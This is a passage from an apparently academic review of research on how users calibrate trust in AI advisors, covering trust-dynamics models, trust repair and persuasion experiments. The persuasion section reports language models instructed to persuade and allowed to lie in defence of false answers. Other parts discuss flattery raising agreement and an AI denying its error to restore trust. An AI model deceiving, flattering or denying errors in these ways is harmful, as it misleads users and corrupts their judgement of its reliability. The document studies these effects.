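| Pay for a backup | 1.80 | 2.24 | 3.50 | 7.54 |

The information is worth 0.23. If the first backup cost only 1.00, less than the 1.12 for delegating, delegating would still have the lower total cost, 6.63 compared with 6.74. The outcome of the Y job is irrelevant to the last decision because ability at Y does not predict ability at X. A user who trusted the partner less at X after a failure at Y would lack what Lee and See call functional specificity.

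Chu and Huang gave seven language models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide when to trust a partner. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. In 32 scenarios where no test was worth buying at its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Of the 108 needless tests bought across all models, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed the next decision.

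Claude Sonnet 5 also missed information it could have gained from the work itself. In 15 scenarios, the best first action had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed how good a partner was, and Sonnet chose it only once. When seven of these scenarios offered similar information as a separate audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time. How often an agent checks is therefore a poor measure of whether its trust is appropriate, because an agent can check too much and still miss what it could learn from the work.

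These results don't show how people would behave. The scenarios also state every probability and cost, and they end after three decisions. A chatbot user has to guess most of these numbers, and accepting an answer often doesn't reveal whether it was right.

### Learning the benchmark from data

When nobody knows the probabilities, an algorithm can try to learn the best policy from experience. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses an option based on the details of a case, receives a reward and adjusts its next choice. This version takes the case and the human's and the AI's answers as input, estimates the best answer, and recommends trusting whoever agrees with that estimate.

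They also propose a measure called trust calibration distance, which is the total reward available minus the total reward obtained. With one point per right answer, the user in the 100-decision example has a distance of 100 − 77 = 23. Her shortfall is only 15 against Guo and colleagues' upper-bound benchmark, which leaves out the 8 cases in which she and the AI were both wrong. The distance includes those 8 errors, which she would have made whether she trusted herself or the AI, so it measures overall performance as much as trust.

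Henrique and Santos tested three bandit algorithms on records of past experiments. In one set of 2,400 predictions about speed dating, people with AI advice were right 64% of the time and the AI alone 70%. The best algorithm reached 94%, but another reached only 40%. A different algorithm performed best on each of the three datasets, so someone starting a new task wouldn't know which to use. Henrique (2026) later ran experiments with 500 participants and reports in *Dynamic Trust Calibration* that people performed significantly better when they could see the algorithm's recommendation.

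A bandit algorithm needs prompt, accurate feedback on how good each decision was, but that feedback may arrive months late or never.

### The objection that many decisions have no benchmark

Benk and Sokol argue that the whole approach suits only "small-world" problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and goals are known. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the AI's claim was justified, but that is little help in judging whether she decided well.

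Benk and Sokol identify three things that trust calibration takes for granted:

- **A correct answer.** The question of which path is shorter has one, but the question of which path will avoid an injury may not have one that anybody can know.
- **A stable reference point.** People often form their preferences while they decide. If the AI changes what a user wants, it also changes the standard by which she would judge its advice.
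- **A fixed decision problem.** Researchers ask whether the hiker should accept the recommendation. She could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker, and choosing among such strategies may be the hardest part of the decision.

They apply this to Guo and colleagues' method, which they say works only once the decision problem is settled. They still accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

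Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, had already made several arguments that serve as replies. The main one is that a researcher who calls people's decisions bad must be able to say what a good decision would have been. Of 39 studies that criticised people's decisions with AI, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out a good decision in at least one condition. Hullman and colleagues consider the other 29 studies' conclusions about bias unjustified.

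They also deny that a vague task is more realistic. People have their own goals in real life, but if an experiment doesn't define success, participants will guess differently and the researcher won't know which problem each was solving. Researchers can still study what people value, as long as they don't present the results as evidence of bad decisions. Anyone who rejects the rational benchmark should defend an alternative with equal rigour.

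Under the benchmark, the quality of a decision also doesn't depend on how it turned out. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast and then sees no rain. She may still have made the best choice given what she knew. Likewise, the hiker's injury doesn't prove that she chose badly. If she cared about safety as well as speed and could estimate the risk of the exposed path, the benchmark could include both.

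Researchers can sometimes compare AIs even when they don't fully know the user's goals. The later paper by Guo and colleagues describes how to test whether one AI provides more useful information than another under a wide range of scoring rules. If one does, researchers can prefer it without knowing exactly how much each kind of error matters. But the test still requires known outcomes, so it doesn't help when the user hasn't thought of the best option or when her goals change as she talks.

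Benk and Sokol respond that classifying all other research as descriptive excludes the decisions that matter most. They propose judging the decision process instead, including whether the user considered her real goals and chose a sensible strategy. They acknowledge that this is difficult and don't provide a way to score it.

### A growth figure and a job offer

Benk and Sokol's objection has little force for the analyst's growth figure, which meets all three of their conditions. If the figure refers to last year, a published statistic can show whether it is right. Talking to the AI doesn't change that statistic, and her options are to keep the figure, check it or delete it. Researchers can estimate how often such figures are wrong and how long a search takes, then work out when she should check. They would have to guess how bad an error would be for her, but they could try several values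 and see whether the recommendation changed.

Now suppose she asks the AI whether to leave her job for a start-up. She will never find out how the other choice would have turned out, so even years later nobody could mark the advice right or wrong. After an hour's conversation she may care more about independence and less about salary, and a researcher would have to decide whether to judge the advice by her old priorities or her new ones. The best option may be one that neither she nor the AI has mentioned, such as asking her employer for a four-day week. An experimenter could avoid these problems by telling participants to maximise their income over five years, but would then be studying a different decision.

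Hullman and colleagues' argument still applies to what a researcher may conclude. A randomised experiment can show that consulting an AI makes people resign more often, but to say that they decided worse, the researcher needs a standard, and neither side has one that covers this case. The rational benchmark can still assess parts of the conversation, such as what the AI tells the analyst about her notice period, the tax on her share options or the start-up's published accounts. She could be perfectly calibrated on all of these and still decide poorly because the AI presented only two options, staying and leaving.

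## How trust rises, falls and recovers

Models of trust dynamics predict how a user's trust will change each time an AI succeeds or fails. While the rational benchmark sets out what the analyst should do about the faulty growth figure, these models predict how far her trust will fall when she finds it and how long it will stay low. Researchers developed them with factory controls and drones, whose operators learned within moments whether the machine had been right.

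### Faults that fade

In an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, explain that Lee and Moray first predicted trust from the plant's current performance and whether a fault had just occurred. That left out memory, so they added terms for the previous trial:

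trust now = φ₁ × trust before + A₁ × (performance now + φ₂ × performance before) + A₂ × (fault now + φ₃ × fault before) + noise

Here φ₁ is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next, A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and φ₂ and φ₃ adjust for the previous trial. Suppose a fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points, φ₁ is 0.6 and φ₃ is zero. If nothing else goes wrong, trust is 1.2 points below normal on the next trial, then 0.72, then 0.43. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

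In this model, a fault lowers trust by the same amount on trial 3 as on trial 50, and its effect always fades. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model adds these influences together without a stated reason, and that it works only where someone can quantify performance and faults.

Gao and Lee's later model also includes self-confidence, and predicts that people prefer automation to manual control when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In the essay experiment by Park and colleagues, trust rose about as fast as self-efficacy fell. If the two ratings are comparable, the preference for the AI grew about twice as fast as trust did.

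### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, give each user two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones:

predicted trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds another fixed weight to b. The two weights and the two starting totals differ from person to person. Larger starting totals make trust harder to change. Someone who starts at 60 and 40 has the same initial trust as someone who starts at 6 and 4, but needs much more evidence to change it. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose average is a / (a + b).

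Suppose the analyst starts with a = 6 and b = 4, and her weights are 1 for a success and 3 for a failure.

| Event | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Four successes | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| One failure | 10 | 7 | 0.59 |
| Eight more successes | 18 | 7 | 0.72 |

One failure lowers the user's trust by more than four successes raise it, and the AI must then succeed eight times in a row to restore the lost trust. An AI that is right 80% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting the next eight right, so the user will probably see another failure before her trust recovers.

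After many interactions the starting totals stop mattering, and trust settles at a level that depends on the AI's reliability (r) and the two weights:

long-run trust = r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

For an AI that is 80% reliable, this is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57. If we read her trust as a probability, she undertrusts the AI by 23 points, and more experience won't close the gap. The AI would have to be right about 92% of the time for her to trust it at 80%. Her trust also becomes harder to change. A failure on the first interaction would have lowered it by 14 points, but after 100 interactions, another failure lowers it by about one.

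### When a large drop is reasonable

Marusich and colleagues say that trust regularly responds more strongly to failures than to successes, and they call this negativity bias. But someone who weighs both equally will often show the same pattern. Suppose a user starts with a = 9 and b = 1, and both weights are 1. A success raises her trust from 90% to 91%, while a failure lowers it to 82%, because she already expected a success and learns little from one. With equal weights, failures move trust more than successes do whenever trust is above 50%. Researchers therefore have to estimate the weights to show bias, because a large drop after an error is not enough evidence.

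Those estimates differ between experiments. Guo and Yang found that failures had more weight than successes for most of their 39 participants. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the model to 130 people who used a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. The average weights were 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure among 91 of them, and 0.43 and 6.48 among another 25. With an AI that is 80% reliable, trust would eventually settle at 82% with the first pair of weights and 21% with the second.

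Unequal weights may therefore cause lasting undertrust in only a minority of users. Even for them, the weights only partly explain the undertrust, because the average starting totals of those 25 people imply an initial trust of just 18%. The larger group's starting totals added up to about 360, so a single early failure would have lowered their trust by a third of a point. These are group averages and may not describe any one person well.

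### How well the models predict ratings

Guo and Yang's participants looked for threats in images from four simulated drones, with an automated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang's model used data from the other 38 people, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for Optimo, a probabilistic model of trust in robots.

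The comparison was not entirely fair to Optimo, which normally also uses people's behaviour, such as when they take over from the robot. Guo and Yang removed those inputs so that all three models used only the drones' performance. They also didn't compare their model with the simplest forecast, that trust will equal the last rating. That forecast might have done well, since most people's trust settled after the early trials.

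The Beta model depends heavily on people's trust ratings. Its error rose from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25th. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to infer a person's trust from their past interactions with a simulated AI, without using that person's own ratings. Across five methods, the correlation between predicted and reported trust in new sessions ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, so even the best accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. None identified moments of especially high or low trust well, which is when an AI would most need to adapt.

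Trust is also harder to predict when success is less clear-cut. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), 45 people searched 100 houses in a simulation, and a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The Beta model's error was 0.127, even though it received a new rating every five houses. Bhat and colleagues counted advice as a success if following it gave the better immediate result. Advice to send the vehicle into an empty house therefore counted as a failure because it wasted time, even if the precaution was sensible. If people update their trust in this way, their trust depends on the AI's luck as well as its skill.

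Another problem is that the Beta model predicts a change in trust after every outcome, but people often report none. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they gave the same estimate as before.

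On average, estimates changed about half as much as a Beta model with equal weights would predict (a slope of 0.494). Among the estimates that changed, the slope was 0.949. The low average can therefore come from many reports that stay the same and a few that move roughly as the model predicts, rather than from everyone underreacting. Biswas and colleagues warn that the second slope covers only reports selected because they moved. An unchanged report also doesn't necessarily mean unchanged confidence, since someone whose confidence fell from 70% to 68% may not bother to move a slider.

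### Three types of trajectory

Guo and Yang, Bhat and colleagues, and Chung and Yang sorted participants into the same three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" change their trust roughly as the Beta model predicts, "disbelievers" have low trust throughout, and "oscillators" have trust that swings widely. Chung and Yang counted 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators.

The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share an author and clustered people on the same two features, their average trust and the size of the model's error. Oscillators are by definition the people whose trust the model predicts badly. In Chung and Yang's study, the model's average error for them was 0.243, compared with 0.057 for the Bayesian group. With a different model, researchers might find that some oscillators follow a pattern of their own.

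Chung and Yang also predicted people's types from personal characteristics such as extraversion and neuroticism, and were right 70% of the time. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been about as accurate, because 70% of participants were, but it would have missed every disbeliever and oscillator.

The disbelievers were more cautious than the Bayesian group, checking the images themselves on 78% of trials compared with 51%. They were not significantly better at detecting threats, and they scored lower on a steering task that competed for their attention (562 points compared with 695).

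### Relationship equity

The models so far treat trust as a response to performance. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) adds relationship equity, the goodwill that accumulates between two partners over all their interactions. Helpful acts and apologies increase it, while errors and rudeness reduce it. The idea comes from research on couples, in which psychologists plotted the running total of positive minus negative expressions over a conversation.

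De Visser and colleagues define equity as the cumulative balance of good and bad acts, but suggest measuring it as the area under the graph of that balance over time, which, unlike the balance itself, gives more weight to early acts. Suppose the analyst has seven good turns and then one bad one, where a good turn adds one point and a bad turn subtracts one. The running total ends at 6, and its values over the eight turns add up to 34. If the bad turn comes first, the total still ends at 6, but the values add up to 20.

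De Visser and colleagues predict that a relationship with plenty of equity can withstand an error, whereas even a small error can damage one with negative equity. The Beta model also predicts that trust changes little after a long record of success, but it predicts an even smaller change after a long record of failure. With both weights set to 1, a failure lowers trust by 1.6 points for a user with a = 40 and b = 10, but by only 0.4 for a user with a = 10 and b = 40, because she already expected it. An experiment could test these predictions by giving one group a good history with an AI and another a bad one, then showing both the same error. De Visser and colleagues present their theory as a set of propositions and say that it is not ready for computation.

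### Apologies, explanations and denials

Low trust can lead people to reject correct advice from an AI. Doctors in one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise. De Visser and colleagues list 15 ways to repair trust after an error. For example, an apology admits fault and expresses regret, an explanation gives the cause without admitting fault, and a denial acknowledges the error but rejects the blame.

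Admitting a mistake seems to repair trust better than ignoring it. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chatbot. They trusted it significantly more when it acknowledged its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust, and early acknowledgement tended to work better. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Pareek and colleagues found that telling users a model had been updated can also help repair trust after a failure.

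The best kind of apology seems to depend on the error. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared pairs of chatbot apologies and generally preferred those that explained what had gone wrong, but they preferred empathic apologies when the chatbot had shown bias and had no clear preference when it had made something up. People may also prefer one apology over another without trusting the chatbot that gives it.

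These experiments offer little guidance on denial, the clearest example of why recovered trust is a poor measure of success. If the AI persuades the analyst that its invented figure was right and her source was wrong, her trust will recover but her calibration will get worse. Even a sincere apology can restore trust without showing that the AI will be any more accurate. In the worked example, a failure lowered trust from 0.71 to 0.59, and an apology that restored half the loss would raise trust as much as three successes. De Visser and colleagues therefore pair repair with "dampening", in which a system lowers expectations after a lucky guess or an error that nobody noticed.

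Srinivasan and Thomason measured how people's reliance on an AI changed when it gave reasons at moments of low or high trust. Participants answered science questions with help from a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. When trust was low, they rejected 65.1% of its right answers that differed from their own, but only 44.4% when it also gave reasons for its answer. When trust was high, they accepted 56.4% of its wrong answers, but only 42.4% when it also gave reasons for the alternative. Each condition had only 30 people, but these changes in behavior show that participants relied on the AI more appropriately, which a rise in trust ratings could not show.

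### Summarising a trajectory

To compare users, researchers reduce each trajectory to a few numbers. Suppose the analyst gives these ratings over ten turns, discovers an error just before the fifth, and is using an AI that is 80% reliable throughout:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (%) | 70 | 74 | 78 | 82 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 70 | 76 | 82 |

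| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | gradient of the straight line that best fits the ratings | 0.2 points per turn |
| Drop | last rating before the error − first rating after it | 82 − 58 = 24 points |
| Recovery time | turns from the first rating after the error until trust regains its earlier level | 5 turns |
| Area between trust and reliability | sum of the absolute gaps between trust and reliability | 90, or 9 points per turn |

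The slope is close to zero because the rises cancel the fall, so it misses the most important event in the session. The drop and the recovery time describe that event but don't show whether her reaction was justified. Judging that requires the AI's reliability, which only the area takes into account. If the AI were 60% reliable, the drop and the recovery time would be the same, but the average gap would grow to 12.2 points. Her trust would be closest to the AI's actual reliability just after the error, and she would overtrust the AI again as her trust recovered.

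Measured recovery also depends on which earlier rating is used as the baseline. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a construction robot averaged 65.3 before people worked with it, 76.5 after it succeeded at a delivery and 57.0 after it failed. When the robot apologised with a sad face, trust rose to 65.6. That rise made up 44% of the drop from the peak, but it was a full recovery compared with the first rating. The rise alone doesn't show that the apology worked, since trust might have recovered without it.

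Some users never regain their earlier trust, and others close the chat. If researchers average recovery times only for the users who recover, they will underestimate how long recovery takes. They should at least report how many users had not recovered by the end of the study.

### Conversations without a visible score

Guo and Yang's model assumes that the AI's ability is constant, that each result is either a success or a failure, and that the user learns the result at once. None of these assumptions holds in the analyst's case. Her AI is better at prose than at figures, a single reply can contain nine good sentences and one invented number, and she may not discover the error until much later.

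Suppose the false figure entered the draft at turn two, she found it at turn eight, and she has the starting totals and weights from the first example. If every reply she didn't question counted as a success, her trust after seven turns was 13 / 17 = 0.76. If she now recounts only turn two as a failure, her trust falls to 12 / 19 = 0.63. If she recounts turns two to seven as failures because they all built on the figure, it falls to 7 / 29 = 0.24. The model has no rule for choosing between these two recounts. It also doesn't account for the delay, because it only counts successes and failures, whereas a real user might be more annoyed to find an error after six turns of wasted work.

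Users who don't see results may rely on other signs of success. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may update their trust according to how confident they are in their own decisions. In their science task, people were right 67% of the time on their own, and the calibrated version of the simulated AI was right 71% of the time. If the people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, the two would agree on about 57% of the two-option questions (0.67 × 0.71 + 0.33 × 0.29). A user who treated agreement as success would therefore underestimate the AI's accuracy by 14 points, but she would overestimate the accuracy of a chatbot that tends to endorse whatever she proposes.

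Some evidence suggests that conversation alone doesn't provide the results these models need. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an assistant's record only when they received ground-truth feedback. In the essay experiment, trust rose although nobody told the writers whether the AI's help was good. Researchers could still fit a Beta model to dialogue by asking users after each turn whether they think the reply was right, and counting their answers as successes and failures. The model would then describe how trust responds to perceived reliability, but someone would have to check the replies to calculate the area between trust and actual reliability.

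## Whether users learn how reliable an AI is

People can learn from experience how far to trust an AI, but in conversation they seem to need someone to tell them which of its answers were right. The best evidence comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues, who published their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing the data.

Each participant discussed five questions with the same advisor. The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record, and the fifth tested whether that record affected its influence. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, a mixed advisor in two of them and an unhelpful advisor in none. Every advisor sided with the participant in two of those four conversations, took the opposite side in the other two, and always disagreed in the fifth.

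The main measure was persuader success, the share of conversations after which the participant chose the advisor's answer. For conversations in which the participant and advisor initially disagreed, this equals the switch fraction. The researchers also measured how far participants' confidence moved towards the advisor's answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Advisor | Track records | Correct answer shown afterwards? | Fifth question |
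|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 undergraduates | GPT-4.5 | Helpful, mixed, unhelpful | Yes | One the participant was unsure about |
| 2 | 128 undergraduates | GPT-4.5 | Helpful, mixed, unhelpful | No | One the participant was unsure about |
| 3 | 420 undergraduates | GPT-4.5 or a one-line hint | Helpful, unhelpful | For about half, at random | The participant's most confident right answer |
| 4 | 386 adults, 263 of whom received advice | GPT-5 or another participant | Helpful, mixed | Yes | One the participant was confident about |

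### With and without feedback

In Experiment 1, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. When they disagreed with the helpful assistant, it persuaded them 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% of the time in the fourth. Over the same period, the rate fell from 56% to 35% for the unhelpful assistant and from 77% to 54% for the mixed assistant. Jones and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their tests of the fifth conversation.

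By the fourth conversation, the helpful and unhelpful assistants were 60 points apart, but at most 36 of those points reflect what participants had learned along the way. The assistants were already 24 points apart in the first conversation, before either had a track record, probably because the helpful assistant had true answers to defend.

In the fifth conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of participants, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful assistants is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). But participants learned much less than they could have. On a two-option question, advice from an assistant that is right half the time provides no information, and if the assistant is always wrong, the other option must be correct. Anyone who expected the unhelpful assistant's record to continue should therefore have kept their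 own answer when it disagreed. Most participants switched, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Experiment 2 was the same except that participants never saw the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded 90% of participants, the mixed one 88%, and the unhelpful one 89%, even though the unhelpful one had given four wrong answers in a row. Persuader success also did not change systematically over the early conversations, which is what the Beta model would predict for people who have no results to count.

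Success rates were already so close to 100% that a good record could raise them only slightly. Jones and colleagues had also run the two experiments at different times, so the participants may have differed. Experiment 3 addressed both problems by assigning feedback at random and using a harder test. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

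| Persuader success in the fifth conversation | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, a helpful record gave the assistant a 46-point advantage in conversation. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant did slightly better than the helpful one, but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that people prefer advisors who are wrong. Only 97 people were in the two groups that conversed without feedback, so a helpful record could still have a true advantage of around 10 points, but an advantage close to 46 points is very unlikely.

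### What participants noticed without feedback

Participants in Experiment 2 could sometimes recognise bad arguments. When they disagreed with the assistant in their first conversation, it persuaded them 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. But the people who repeatedly encountered false arguments were no more sceptical by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

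This ability to resist falsehoods depended on how confident participants were in their first answer. Combining all four experiments, the researchers estimate that a language model arguing for the truth had an advantage over one arguing for a falsehood of about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. People usually ask an AI about things they are unsure of, where they would have almost no such protection.

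The design also removed a clue that people often have in real life, which is how often an AI agrees with them on things they feel sure of. For the early conversations, the researchers chose two questions that each participant had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently answered incorrectly, so the helpful and unhelpful assistants each agreed with the participant exactly twice. In real life, an analyst might be right about 90% of the facts she feels sure of in her own market. An AI that was always right would agree with her on 90% of them and one that was always wrong would agree on 10%, so she could tell the two apart without looking anything up.

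Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people did adjust to an advisor's quality without feedback. In the second, people came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them, which helps only if the shared answers tend to be right. The new experiments therefore show that people fail to learn how reliable an advisor is when they have neither feedback nor useful knowledge of their own, but they are weaker evidence about experts.

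### Why the fifth conversation is not comparable with the others

In Experiment 1, the unhelpful assistant's success appears to jump from 35% in the fourth conversation to 61% in the fifth. Participants had not forgiven it. Their average confidence in their first answers was 91% for the early questions and 21% for the fifth, and unsure people are easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues estimate how often someone would switch by chance as:

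chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

This gives about 5% for the early questions and 40% for the fifth. The unhelpful assistant was therefore about 30 points above chance in the fourth conversation and 21 points above it in the fifth.

Experiment 3 has the opposite problem. Participants were hardest to persuade on the fifth question, so the helpful assistant's success rate with feedback fell from 90% to 67% even though it had made no mistakes in between.

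Experiment 4 used equally confident answers throughout, but a helpful advisor was right in every early conversation and in only half of the fifth ones, and true answers are easier to defend. In the planned comparison, the helpful language model's success rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the fifth, which could be chance. A fairer baseline is the first conversation with a mixed advisor, which was also right about half the time. Against that baseline, success rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), though another reasonable comparison gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). As Jones and colleagues conclude, trust in language models mostly starts high and falls with errors, but a good record may add a little trust.

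### Hints and human advisors

With feedback, participants in Experiment 3 also learned to follow the helpful hints more than the unhelpful ones. The gap was 19 points, compared with 46 in conversation, but hints persuaded few people to begin with. A helpful record multiplied the odds of success by about five for hints and eight for conversations, and the researchers could not distinguish these effects statistically. People may learn that a source tends to be right, as they would with a barometer, while conversation may make the source more persuasive whatever its record.

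Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants following the same instructions to persuade. GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of all conversations and human advisors in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and human advisors 50%, so GPT-5 had an advantage before it had any track record.

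GPT-5 also gained more from a good record than human advisors did. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90% of participants if it had been helpful before and 55% if its record was mixed. The figures for human advisors were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants estimated that helpful people and helpful models had made errors at similar rates, but only the models received higher reliability ratings.

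The quality of the arguments may explain this. The researchers assigned positions at random, so human advisors often had to defend an answer they did not believe or understand. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. One advisor claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback could show participants that such an advisor's answer was right, but the explanation gave them little reason to follow later advice. The experiment compares a language model with untrained strangers, and a physics teacher might have done much better.

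### An advisor with orders to persuade

The researchers told the language models to win participants over and build rapport, and allowed them to lie, so the models' success rates don't show how often users accept an ordinary chatbot's mistakes. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may correct itself when a user objects. The models in these experiments gave up their position, against instructions, in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood. When they gave way in a disagreement, they succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 71% otherwise.

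The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Jones and colleagues note that an AI might argue better for an answer it chose itself. A model told to defend a false answer can also contradict itself visibly, whereas an ordinary error may appear in an otherwise sound explanation with no sign that anything is wrong.

Ordinary errors are also rarer, which makes them harder to learn from. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of giving four right answers in a row, so most users would see no errors in four conversations even with perfect feedback. Participants who couldn't identify an assistant that was always wrong would have been very unlikely to notice one that was wrong a tenth of the time.

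Participants in Experiment 1 learned from feedback that the unhelpful assistant was wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to deceive them. Afterward, they rated the likelihood of honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. A user can work with an AI that makes mistakes by checking its figures, but should probably stop using one that is trying to deceive her.

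Participants also had little at stake. They received no reward for accuracy, and conversations in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average. People might learn faster when errors have consequences for them.

### Warmth and conversational style

If users don't know whether an answer is right, they may judge it by how the AI talks. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label tactics in 3,563 conversations. Assistants that flattered the participant in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of succeeding as those that didn't. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so participants who were already friendly or receptive may have attracted more of it.

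*The Decision to Verify* randomly assigned half of its 199 participants to see neutral answers from a chatbot and the rest to see friendly ones. Each participant answered six factual questions, each shown with the chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. The friendly answers had the same content as the neutral ones, but added "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and a friendly offer of more help at the end. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

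Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer (coefficient 0.72, p = 0.03), and the estimate for right answers was almost the same (0.66, p = 0.06). The paper presents the effect as specific to wrong answers because the estimate for right answers missed the usual threshold for significance. The simpler reading is that a warm manner makes people agree more, whether or not the chatbot is right. In the terms used earlier, warmth seems to raise the level of reliance without affecting discrimination.

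A conversational style can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found this information more credible when the assistant's style was highly conversational. Because all the answers were false, the experiment can't show whether that style would also make people believe true answers more. It also measures only a first impression, since each participant asked one question.

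Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could check the answer. Some saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had a button they could click to check it, some had to click the button to continue, and some had neither icon nor button. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked, but they may already have been more sceptical. Participants did not choose whether to see the warning icon, and it did not reduce trust.

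### When checking does not help

In *The Decision to Verify*, whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and no more likely on later questions than on earlier ones.

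People who visited more websites were also no more accurate. The choice of questions makes this hard to interpret as evidence against web search. The researchers picked questions on which sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. For example, the chatbot sometimes named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page also put Venezuela ahead. A participant who checked that page would have seen the wrong answer confirmed and might have become more confident in the chatbot.

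People who consulted other AI tools gave more correct answers, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. People who consult several AIs may therefore be more accurate for reasons other than the extra consultation.

Participants who reported more trust in chatbots visited fewer websites. The paper treats this as an effect of prior trust, but participants rated their trust after the task. Someone who had just found three errors by checking websites might report less trust as a result.

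### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show the steps that led to an answer, which gives users something to inspect when they can't check the answer itself. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to review an AI's answers to six yes-or-no questions. Each answer came with reasoning that either was sound or contained a planted error. Both sound and flawed reasoning could end with a statement of certainty, a statement of doubt or neither.

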